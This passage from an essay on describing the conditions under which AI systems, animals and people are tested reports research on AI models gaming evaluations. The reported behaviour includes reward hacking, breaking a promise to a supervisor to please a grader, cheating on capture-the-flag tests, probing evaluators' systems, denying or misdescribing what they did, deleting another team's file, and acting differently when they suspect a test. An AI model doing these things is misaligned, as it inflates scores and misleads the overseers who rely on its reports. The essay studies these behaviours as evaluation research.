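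On five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 scored about the same on both members of each pair, but some of the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", which makes sorting harder, o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It formed acronyms correctly 99.9% of the time from second letters and 100% of the time from first letters, but second letters took far more reasoning, so someone looking only at the scores would have missed that the rare task was harder.

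The percentages for o1 are now out of date, but testers can still look for the extra reasoning in any model that gets everything right. Developers now reward models for solving problems as well as for predicting text, so "text from the internet" no longer adequately describes the training environment. McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's strengths and weaknesses to both kinds of training.

Another experiment measures a model's leanings more directly. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma and Llama models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters are no evidence for any shift, so the likelihood in Bayes' rule is the same for every shift and the answer depends only on the model's prior preference. Every model preferred some shifts to others, and these preferences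 differed between models. Two models can therefore have different expectations on the same test, even when the test favours no answer.

The effect of a task's rarity also depends on the size of the model. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified network that has room for a limited number of features and learns the most useful ones first. A feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. Suppose one task makes up 90% of the training and another 10%, and each has three features that contribute 4, 2 and 1. The common task's features have values of 3.6, 1.8 and 0.9, and the rare task's have values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A network with room for three features will learn all of the common task and none of the rare one, however long it trains, while a network with room for six will learn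 both.

Huang and colleagues trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text to which they had added new tasks at controlled rates. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. We therefore cannot tell from training data alone which tasks will be unfamiliar to a model, because a small model may have seen a task many times and retained nothing from it.

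### When training rewards a distinction

Frequency describes a training environment only roughly. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) describes it more exactly, in terms of which states of the world a model needs to tell apart to predict text as well as possible.

In a hypothetical body of text, two mushrooms, one edible and one poisonous, look and cook alike and are mentioned equally often. In 99% of contexts, such as recipes, which mushroom the text is about makes no difference to predicting the next word. In the other 1%, the next word is always "live" for the edible one and "die" for the poisonous one. A model that treats the two as the same can at best give each word a probability of one half in those contexts. This adds one bit of prediction error, the uncertainty in a coin toss, each time, or 0.01 bits per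 word on average. If the text contained only recipes, treating the mushrooms as the same would add no error.

Dalla Riva proves the general version. For a model that merges some states of the world,

lowest possible error = unavoidable error + average divergence within the merged groups.

The divergence measures how much the correct predictions differ between states that the model has merged. Training gives a model reason to separate states A and B exactly when there is some chance of meeting a context c in which

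P(next word | c, A) ≠ P(next word | c, B).

If training also favours simple representations, a small gain in prediction may not justify keeping a distinction. The gain must exceed the penalty for the added complexity. Separating two equally common mushrooms adds one bit of complexity, so merging them is better if the penalty is more than 0.01 per bit. Dalla Riva assumes this preference for simplicity and does not claim that real training follows it exactly.

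The model can fail when someone uses it in an environment that requires finer distinctions than its training did. A model trained only on recipes might describe both mushrooms well enough for a cook but be dangerous to someone foraging. Its average training error would not reveal this danger.

Dalla Riva adds that if a model with fixed weights cannot separate two states under any prompt, no prompting strategy will help. This is true but close to a tautology. "Any prompt" includes prompts that explain the difference, so we cannot use the result to identify which distinctions a real model is unable to make. A model may also retain distinctions that its training never required.

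The experiments used very small models, whose behaviour is easier to examine. One experiment trained models on code in Lisp, a language full of nested brackets, and varied how much of the code kept its brackets. It then measured how much more predictable valid code was to each model than code with scrambled brackets. The difference was −0.002, essentially zero, for a model that had seen no brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of the training code had them, and 0.78 when all of it did. None of the training text was labelled as correct or incorrect, so the models learned the distinction just by predicting code in which it mattered.

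In another experiment, models trained on English, French and German predicted Italian and Finnish text less accurately, and the undeciphered Voynich manuscript less accurately still. Their predictions also differed more from one another as the text became less familiar. Models that seem interchangeable on familiar text may therefore differ considerably on unfamiliar text, so their ranking on one kind of text is weak evidence about their ranking on another.

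The mathematics concerns the best possible predictor, which real training may not find, so whether it describes large models is an open question. But the mushroom example shows why a list of topics describes training data poorly. A collection can contain thousands of pages about mushrooms without a single sentence in which it matters which mushroom is which.

### Contamination and equal experience

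Contamination happens when a test's questions or answers have appeared in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that testers think it worked out. Testers can write new questions after the model's training ends, but Musawi and Lu point out that outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has continued training on newer material, and that new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones.

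One proposal is to generate questions from a rule, as with shift ciphers, so that there are too many to memorise. This prevents a model from recalling most of the answers, but it does not make the test equally familiar to everyone. GPT-4o did far better with Caesar's shift of three than with a shift of six, even though the messages were new in both cases. Musawi and Lu count this kind of familiarity as contamination too. It seems more useful to distinguish having seen the answers from having practised that kind of problem, because people acquire most of their abilities through practice, and it isn't considered cheating.

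Testers can estimate how much a model relies on memory by changing the facts it is given. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, built two versions of a football database, one accurate and one with altered details such as players' birth dates and clubs' countries. They asked 214 matched questions about each version and told the models to use only the tables. GPT-5.4-Mini was equally accurate on both versions when it only had to look up one entry. When it had to combine tables, its accuracy was 10 percentage points lower on the altered version, and when it also had to compare or order events, its accuracy was 19 points lower. In many of the explanations Wang and Liu inspected, models justified their answers with real-world facts that contradicted the table.

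Because the questions and the steps needed to answer them were the same, the drop is good evidence that familiar facts interfered with the models' answers. However, the models were fairly small, and they were not told to reason step by step. Such an instruction might have reduced the problem. The score on the altered tables is more relevant for a company whose private records never appeared on the internet.

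Experience can also differ during the test itself. Lampinen (2024), in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, re-examined a finding that people were better than language models at sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. The people had received instructions and substantial training on the task, while the models had received neither. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with some examples, much less than the people's training, they did better than the people had, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Lampinen's reanalysis of the original data also suggested that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

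The earlier comparison tested people who had been trained for the task against models that had not. Lampinen's comparison is fairer, but it does not make their experience equal, and probably no comparison could. A large language model has read more text than a person could in many lifetimes, while a person has spent years talking to people and handling objects. People and models may learn different things even from the same ten practice questions.

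Testers can match the experience that matters for their question. To find out who can do a job on the first morning, they should give nobody any practice. To find out who could learn it, they should give everyone practice and report the scores before and after. If they want to know whether a model has a general method, they should compare its scores on common and rare versions of the same problem, since a general method should work about equally well on both.

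### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, takes its tasks from the environment of use. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The projects include design, architecture, animation, video, audio, game development and data analysis. The index leaves out work that depends on talking with the client, such as tutoring, or on being part of a team, such as project management.

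When the index appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Because the projects are real commissions, this improvement is better evidence about paid work than a rise in exam scores would be.

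The 41% success rate covers only the kinds of work in the index, so it does not show that AI can do 41% of freelance work, let alone 41% of jobs. If the kinds of work that the index leaves out made up half of all freelance projects, the agent's overall success rate could be anywhere from 21%, if it failed at all of them, to 71%, if it succeeded at all of them. Researchers would have to test the missing kinds of work to narrow that range. The success rate also depends on the mix of projects in the index, as with any test whose items are not a representative sample.

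A freelance project also comes with a written brief and the necessary files, whereas employees often have to find out what is wanted. A manager who read the 41.3% as the chance that an agent could replace an employee would be assuming that this part of the job is easy.

### Driverless cars

Engineers who build driverless cars already have a formal way to describe an environment of use. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to drive itself, such as particular areas, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A regulator can approve a car for some conditions and not others, without having to decide whether it drives well in general.

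Waymo's record shows why it is useful to describe the environment a system was trained and tested in. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). But on 11 November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

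Both facts can be true because an average over all miles depends mostly on the most common conditions. Suppose human drivers crash equally often everywhere, and driverless cars have 84% fewer crashes than people on 98% of their miles but 20% more on the other 2%. Overall, they would still have 82% fewer. Injury-crash counts also leave out incidents in which a car drives into a closure and hits nothing.

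The freeway incidents show that "freeways" was too broad a description. Waymo's cars had trouble with closed lanes and with police directing traffic, which are rare on any given mile but certain to come up eventually. Like the two mushrooms, an open freeway and a closed one can nearly always be treated the same way, but occasionally the difference is dangerous. The incidents don't cast doubt on the 82%, which is strong evidence about the driving the cars had mostly done. They also don't establish that the cars are worse than people on freeways in general, since human drivers sometimes enter closures too, and a few incidents don't give a rate without a count of the miles driven.

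### What to include in a description

A useful description of a test environment covers the range of tasks the test is meant to represent, how its designers chose the items, and what they left out. It gives results separately for conditions that might matter, including rare ones where mistakes are serious, so that readers can reweight the results for their own purposes. For example, a hospital where emergencies are ten times as common as in the test could give more weight to the results for emergencies.

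It also covers each participant's experience. For people, that means their training, instructions and practice. For an AI system, it means the date of the test items, any examples in the prompt, and whatever the developer can disclose about the training data and later training. Developers seldom disclose everything, but testers can partly make up for this by including familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same problem, as McCoy and colleagues did with ciphers and Wang and Liu did with tables. A large gap between scores on the two versions is a warning that performance may not carry over to unfamiliar work, even if nobody knows exactly what the system learned from.

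A description of the environment of use needs to list the distinctions that a good decision depends on, such as whether a road is closed or whether a company's records differ from public ones. It should also state what the system should do in conditions outside the list, so that testers can check whether it does it. For example, a driverless car can pull over, and a language model can hand a question to a person.

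No two environments are identical in every detail, so a description could go on forever. Barack and Jaegle left open which features of a context can vary without making it a new one. For practical purposes, a feature belongs in the description if changing it would alter the systems' scores or ranking enough to affect someone's decision. A description of a car's environment can therefore omit the colour of the seats but must include a police officer in the road. Testers have to vary features to find out which ones matter, as Bitterman did with hungry fish, and revise the description when an incident reveals one they missed.

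## Describing what is rewarded and how hard the system tries

Two systems can behave differently in the same environment because they have different goals. Comparing their scores to measure ability assumes that both were trying to do the task, and about equally hard. *Structured evaluation of rodent behavioral tests used in drug discovery research* points out that an animal's performance always reflects both its ability and its motivation, so a test can detect differences in ability only if motivation is equal. In practice, experimenters try to give every animal enough motivation to do its best.

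### Checking motivation in animals

As Bitterman noted, it is hard to tell whether a reward is worth as much to one species as to another, and small amounts of food may not motivate some animals at all. Hahn and Rose (2020), in *Working Memory as an Indicator for Comparative Cognition*, suggest a different reward for a snake that eats once a month, such as getting from a cold place to a warm one.

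Individuals of the same species also differ in which foods they want. In *Better, Not Just More*, experimenters offered piglets a range of foods, and some piglets refused half of them completely. The piglets chose savoury foods such as cheese and sausage more than half the time, although earlier experiments with pigs had mostly used sweet rewards or standard feed. Giving every animal the same food therefore standardises the procedure but does not make the animals equally motivated.

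A preference test can check whether animals want the food before an experiment begins. For *Evaluating the accuracy of facial expressions as emotion indicators across contexts*, researchers offered each of 28 dogs a choice of cheese or sausage ten times. Every dog chose at least eight times, so all went on to a test that used food to produce anticipation and frustration. But this only shows that an animal wants the food at the start, and *Factors Influencing Individual Variation in Farm Animal Cognition* cites evidence that orang-utans' preferences change over time.

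Experimenters can also make food more attractive by restricting it before the test, for example to 70% of what the animals would eat freely. But according to *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a hungrier animal may find it harder to hold back from food, and so do worse on a test of self-control. An experimenter who responded to a low score by feeding the animal less could lower the score further.

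Some animals stop taking part in a test, which can be a sign of low motivation. *Coping with Uncertainty*, a study of woodpecker finches from two habitats, had no direct measure of motivation, so it used indirect ones, including the number of trials in which a bird could remove either of two lids but removed neither within the first five minutes. Some apes in the ephemeral-reward task also hit the trays and refused to continue. But an animal may also give up because it cannot do the task, so refusals are most informative when the task is easy and the reward is the same.

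Rewards can also differ when animals are compared with people. In *Continuous or discrete magnitudes?*, cats and dogs chose between amounts of real food and ate what they chose, while people were given instructions and chose between pictures for no reward. A difference between people and the animals could therefore come from how they judge quantities or from what they stood to gain.

### The training reward, the scoring rule and the prompt

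Hunger doesn't motivate an AI system, but its goal can be harder to identify than an animal's. Developers reward some behaviour during training, which shapes what the system tends to do. The prompt states a goal, and the test has a scoring rule that the system may never see. The rewarded behaviour, the stated goal and the scoring rule often agree, but they can differ.

Suppose developers reward a model whenever its code passes automatic checks, and a benchmark also uses automatic checks to score its repairs to faulty programs. A model that has learned to recognise the checks and produce the expected outputs could score well without repairing anything. Developers call this reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that evaluators increasingly need to consider such loopholes, because models may have had chances to learn to exploit them in training.

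The scoring rule can also decide which system ranks first without any loophole. Suppose system A answers every question and is right 70% of the time. System B is right on 60% of the questions, wrong on 2% and declines to answer the other 38%. If a right answer earns one point, an error costs c points and no answer earns nothing, then

average score = share right − c × share wrong.

| Cost of an error | System A | System B |
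|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.595 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

B scores higher than A once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.36 points. Each system gives the same answers in every row. A might be more useful for suggesting ideas that someone will check, and B for answering questions about drug doses.

The right policy also depends on the rule. A system with probability p of being right on a question can expect p − c(1 − p) points from answering, so answering pays only if

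p > c/(1 + c).

If errors carry no penalty, the system should always answer. If each error loses one point, it should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and if each loses nine points, only when it is more than 90% sure.

B therefore loses points by skipping questions when errors carry no penalty. If each question had four options, guessing at random on the ones it skipped would raise its score from 60% to about 69.5%, almost level with A. Most of A's ten-point lead could come from guessing. Testers can check this by stating the scoring rule in the prompt. If A still answers everything when errors lose a point, either it can't identify which of its answers are doubtful or it doesn't use that information. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and missing answers lets readers apply whatever penalty fits their work.

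### Whether models use the abilities they have

A clear goal and a sensible scoring rule do not guarantee that a model will use its abilities fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how far models do. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (achievable performance − random performance),

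where achievable performance is what the model would manage if it made full use of its abilities. A value of 1 means full use, and 0 means the model does no better than acting at random.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of several blocks in a simulated world. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement was noisy. Suppose random choices would give a tower of 15 cm, the model can measure well enough to build one of 17 cm, and it builds one of 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that was worse at measuring, and could have reached only 16 cm, would score 1 for the same tower.

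To estimate what was achievable, the researchers asked each model to work out only the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and chose the two blocks that looked tallest.

All eight models took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Longer prompts did not explain this drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and continued without doing so. Two older GPT models were excellent at building an arrangement they were given, but no better than the others when they also had to plan it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

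The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model. But the tasks all came from the same simulated world, and the models date from early 2025 or before, so the method is now more useful than the figures.

The method also assumes that models try hard on the small tasks that reveal their abilities. A model that made equally little effort on small and large tasks would look fully goal-directed. If a model always fails, its behaviour alone may not show whether it lacks the ability or isn't pursuing the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem by also looking for plans and goal-related information in the model's internal activity. Finding a plan would suggest that the model is pursuing the goal but lacks the ability, though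 a model can hold information that it does not use.

A system that doesn't seem to be trying hard may be working towards a different goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. They compare this to an animal that saves energy while it works for food.

### Models that side with the grader

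In training, an automated grader often determines which outputs earn a reward. A model that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims for the grader's approval behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

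Researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other swapped the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers left the preferences out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve them there or recognise the set-up as a test.

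Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 coding tests, the average tendency to follow the grader also rose during training, though the amount varied by test.

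The 87% is close to how often the late version broke promises before it read any documents. The belief that honesty would be rewarded changed its behaviour most. A model like this could do very well on an honesty test simply because it expected the grader to value honesty, so the score would be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

These results do not show how the released o3 behaves, since it was trained further. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs. A model may think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. Testers who find reward-seeking in one niche still have to look for it in others.

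### Cheating on tests

A model that pursues a high score by any available means can appear to have an ability it lacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests where models must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test.

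Every model that AISI checked for this behaviour tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. One test was impossible because of a mistake in its set-up, but the model kept trying and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own systems. Such persistence would count as strong goal-directedness if the goal were simply to find the string.

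AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats. Asking the models afterwards was unreliable, because they often failed to admit what they had done or described it as allowed. AISI therefore reads the records of its tests before publishing results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has raised the scores. Cheating significantly affected the assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another organisation that evaluates AI models.

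Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much cheating can raise a score. Twenty-two models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks and, with the ordinary prompt, passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating made some models' scores as much as five times too high. Forbidding cheating, listing the banned methods and threatening automatic failure reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the harshest prompt, and four cheated more when told not to.

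The lower pass rate is not an exact measure of ability either, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Without cheating, it might have failed all the tasks it passed by cheating, or solved them all, so the average, originally 41.5%, could lie anywhere between 26.1% and 41.5%. To narrow the range, testers would have to close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

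Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched publicly in December 2026, covers more recent models and more ordinary tasks. It measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker and from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
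| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent met the stated goal in a way the person would not have wanted.

Small differences are unreliable because the uncertainty is large. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be due to chance.

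Subtracting a model's cheating rate in this table from its score on another benchmark would still be a mistake, because how often a model cheats depends on what shortcuts a task offers and how hard the task is to do honestly. A low rate makes a model's other scores somewhat more credible, but testers need to look for cheating in the runs that produced those scores.

### Awareness of being tested

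A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and it could believe it without acting any differently. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked test awareness to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was or which way it went. The direction matters because a score will overstate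 how well a model does in use if the model tries harder or behaves better when it suspects a test, and understate it if the model holds back.

One way to measure the effect is to run the same task with and without a statement that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports this comparison for a task that contained a tempting shortcut. When the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

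The author calls this work tentative. It took a couple of days, the comparison used one environment, and the model may have suspected a test even without the extra line. Still, the difference between the two prompts was large for Fable 5.2. It did much better than Fable 5.1 without the line, and its advantage looked even larger with the line, so a tester who used only the prompt with the line would have overestimated how much the newer model had improved.

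### Compute, time and cost

How much effort is worthwhile depends on whose time and resources it uses. In the block-building task, each measurement had an error of about 10% of the block's height, or 0.8 cm for a block 8 cm high. Averaging n independent measurements divides the typical error by √n, so four measurements reduce it to 0.4 cm and sixteen to 0.2 cm. When extra measurements carry no penalty, as in Everitt and colleagues' task, a model should keep measuring. If each one took a minute of someone's time, stopping after four could be the better decision, even though the tower might be lower.

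Time, money and computing power therefore belong in a description of what the niche rewards. Suppose one system solves 80% of tasks at $4 per attempt, and another solves 75% at $2. If a solved task is worth v dollars, the average gain per attempt is 0.80v − 4 for the first and 0.75v − 2 for the second. The first is the better choice only if a solved task is worth more than $40. Delay can matter in the same way, since a correct answer that takes an hour may be worthless to a doctor in an emergency.

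The same model can also have several scores, because users can often choose how much computing it does before it answers. Anthropic obtained Claude Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index at a high effort setting, so a gap between that score and another model's score at low effort could partly reflect the difference in effort. Testing each model with several amounts of computing would show whether one leads at every amount or only when it can use more.

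Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, found in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Gemini 4 Neon scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task.

The choice could change if cheating is expensive. Suppose Fable costs $4 per task and Neon $2, and each cheats as often at work as in Gray Swan's scenarios. Across 100 tasks, Neon would save $200 but cheat on about four more tasks than Fable. The saving would disappear if each case of cheating did more than about $51 of damage. That threshold is illustrative, because the rates are uncertain and a company's tasks may offer more or fewer shortcuts.

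## Describing the body, the input and the tools

A system can use only the information that reaches it and the actions available to it. Bees can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't, but they can't see red, so a test of colour vision could favour either species depending on the colours it uses. Biologists use the term umwelt, which goes back to Jakob von Uexküll in the early twentieth century, for the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on. An AI model also has an umwelt, which depends on the form of its input and on the memory, tools and actions that its harness allows.

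### Whether capable systems represent the world in the same way

A representation is a pattern of activity inside a brain or an artificial neural network that stands for something. Two systems are aligned to the extent that they treat the same things as similar, for instance if both represent a dog as more like a wolf than a teapot. Researchers have found striking alignment between networks with very different designs, even when one learned from pictures and another from text, and between networks and human brains.

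According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, this happens because all these systems are learning about the same world. Given enough data and capacity, they should all arrive at the same representation of it. Any remaining differences would be errors or signs of incomplete learning.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems align only where they face similar constraints. These include an animal's senses, movements, goals and energy supply, or a network's architecture, training data and training objective. Two systems can therefore differ without either being wrong. A network that identifies dog breeds, for example, uses different features from one that detects tumours, and neither is a better model of the world. Sharper senses aren't always an advantage either. We would need a brain about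 ten times as large to see everything in view as sharply as we see what we look at directly.

Bosch and colleagues attribute the alignment found so far to the networks sharing a human umwelt. Most vision networks learn from photographs that people took of places where people live, and many learn to sort the photographs into categories that people named. But the networks still differ systematically from people. For example, most ordinary vision networks rely more on texture and less on shape than people do.

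These differences are good evidence that current systems have not converged, but they do not refute the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns what would happen with far more data and capacity. Bosch and colleagues doubt that more of either would be enough, since a bee with a bigger brain would still have a bee's senses and needs. Researchers could test this by training increasingly large networks on data such as bats' echoes. The Platonic hypothesis would gain support if their representations grew steadily more like those of networks trained on photographs. The result would depend on how researchers measured alignment, because a method with many adjustable parameters can make two systems look more alike than they are.

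### Giving people and machines comparable tests

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that comparisons between people and machines should be as species-fair as comparisons between animals. A difference in scores is evidence of a difference in ability only if the test did not constrain one side more than the other.

Image recognition shows why it matters to describe the input. Some networks name the objects in pictures as accurately as people do, but their accuracy falls sharply after changes too small for a person to notice. Voudouris and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks rely on superficial features. Firestone points out that human eyes may be unable to register some of these changes. People might then keep naming the objects correctly partly because their eyesight is less precise, not because they understand objects better.

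The available answers can also differ. A network that has to choose from a fixed list of labels may call a patch of meaningless static an armadillo, while a person can just call it static. When Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people the network's labels to choose from, they could often pick the one the network had chosen.

Firestone suggests making comparisons fairer by giving machines human limitations, giving people the machines' limitations, or adapting the task to each. These changes help compare abilities, but they may not help predict performance in use. A driverless car that misreads an altered road sign is dangerous even if a person with sharper eyes would misread it too.

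*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a related bias, in which people dismiss an ability because a machine achieves it in an unfamiliar way, or hold machines to standards that people would not meet.

### How input and answer formats hide ability

Language models process text in chunks called tokens, which can make arithmetic harder in a way that people never experience. Suppose a model splits long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left, and has to add 1234567 and 89012345. It receives the first as 123, 456 and 7, and the second as 890, 123 and 45. The last group contains only units in the first number but tens and units in the second, so the columns do not line up.

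Writing the numbers as 1,234,567 and 89,012,345 makes the groups of digits line up. Singh and Strouse (2024), whose work Voudouris and colleagues cite, found that adding commas made OpenAI's models of the time much more accurate. The sums were the same, so the models were better at addition than their scores without commas suggested. Those scores were still relevant to anyone who planned to paste in numbers without commas.

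The way a model has to answer can have a similar effect. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) studies what a test requires apart from the ability it is meant to measure, such as understanding the question. To find out whether a model can tell good grammar from bad, a tester can ask it directly or check whether it assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical version of it. The second method does not require the model to understand a question about grammar.

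Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding methods of testing grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning. Models did better with the less demanding methods, and the difference was greatest for smaller or less trained models. A demanding format can therefore exaggerate the gap between two models. Suppose a large model answers 90% of the questions correctly in an easy format and a small one answers 83%. If a harder format lowers the large model's score by 2 points and the small one's by 20, the gap grows from 7 points to 25.

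A sentence may be probable just because its words are common, though, so testers who read probabilities have to match the two sentences closely. Reading probabilities also doesn't test whether the model can produce an answer, which a user may need it to do.

### The Animal-AI environment

The Animal-AI environment is a simulated three-dimensional arena based on tests from animal research. An agent has a limited time to move among walls, ramps, tunnels and see-through barriers and collect balls that stand for food. In some tasks it has to go round a barrier to reach food it can see, and in others it has to remember food that has rolled out of sight.

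*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 AI agents, including the two best from a 2019 competition. The children and the agents did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were much better at detours and at keeping track of hidden objects. Both groups did badly on tasks that required tools.

In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf and colleagues (2024) put language models in the same arena. The model received an image and wrote short commands, such as turning by a certain angle or moving forward a certain distance. A program carried them out and sent back a new image. The models completed some tasks without special training, but children did better overall. The three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how current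 models would do.

The arena was the same for everyone, but the umwelt differed. Children watched a moving picture and could change course at any moment, while a language model saw still images between its commands. If a ball rolled behind a wall between two images, the model could fail a test of object permanence because it never saw where the ball went. Testers could check this explanation by sending the model images more often, or by showing children the same still images.

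### Whether intelligence needs a body

Some researchers hold that a system needs contact with the world, and perhaps a body, to understand anything. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared a system that defines symbols only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a later version of the argument, by Bender and Koller (2020), in which a clever octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and impersonates one islander to the other. It can make small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fighting off a bear, it doesn't know what to say because it has never encountered anything the words refer to.

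This argument requires contact with the world, but not necessarily through a body. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an AI agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback on its use of the word "delete". However, this feedback mostly arrives as more text, and it changes the model's weights only if developers use it in later training.

There is also evidence that a model can learn something about how the world is arranged from text alone. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that models trained only on text represented colour words in an arrangement similar to that of human colour perception. Representing colours this way is not the same as seeing them, but it is more than the octopus argument would lead us to expect.

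In the interview with Eppe, Oudeyer said that the body is central for some organisms in some environments and less important for others. He considers it central to human language, because many words describe what a body can do and what happens when it does it. A system without a body like ours would therefore have great difficulty understanding language as people do. A body might matter less in an environment where physics matters less.

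Mathematics seems to be such a case. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which has no body, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. Even if the model could do this only because it learned its mathematics from people who have bodies, that would make bodies necessary only for producing the knowledge, not for using it to solve a new problem. Oudeyer's position fits the evidence better than the claim that every kind of intelligence needs a body.

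### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case of a harness changing a score. The player gets no instructions and has to discover each game's rules and goal (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Each turn, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and presses one of a few keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green for "go", so that knowledge of these would not help.

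The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each completed level, up to a cap,

level score = (human actions / player's actions)².

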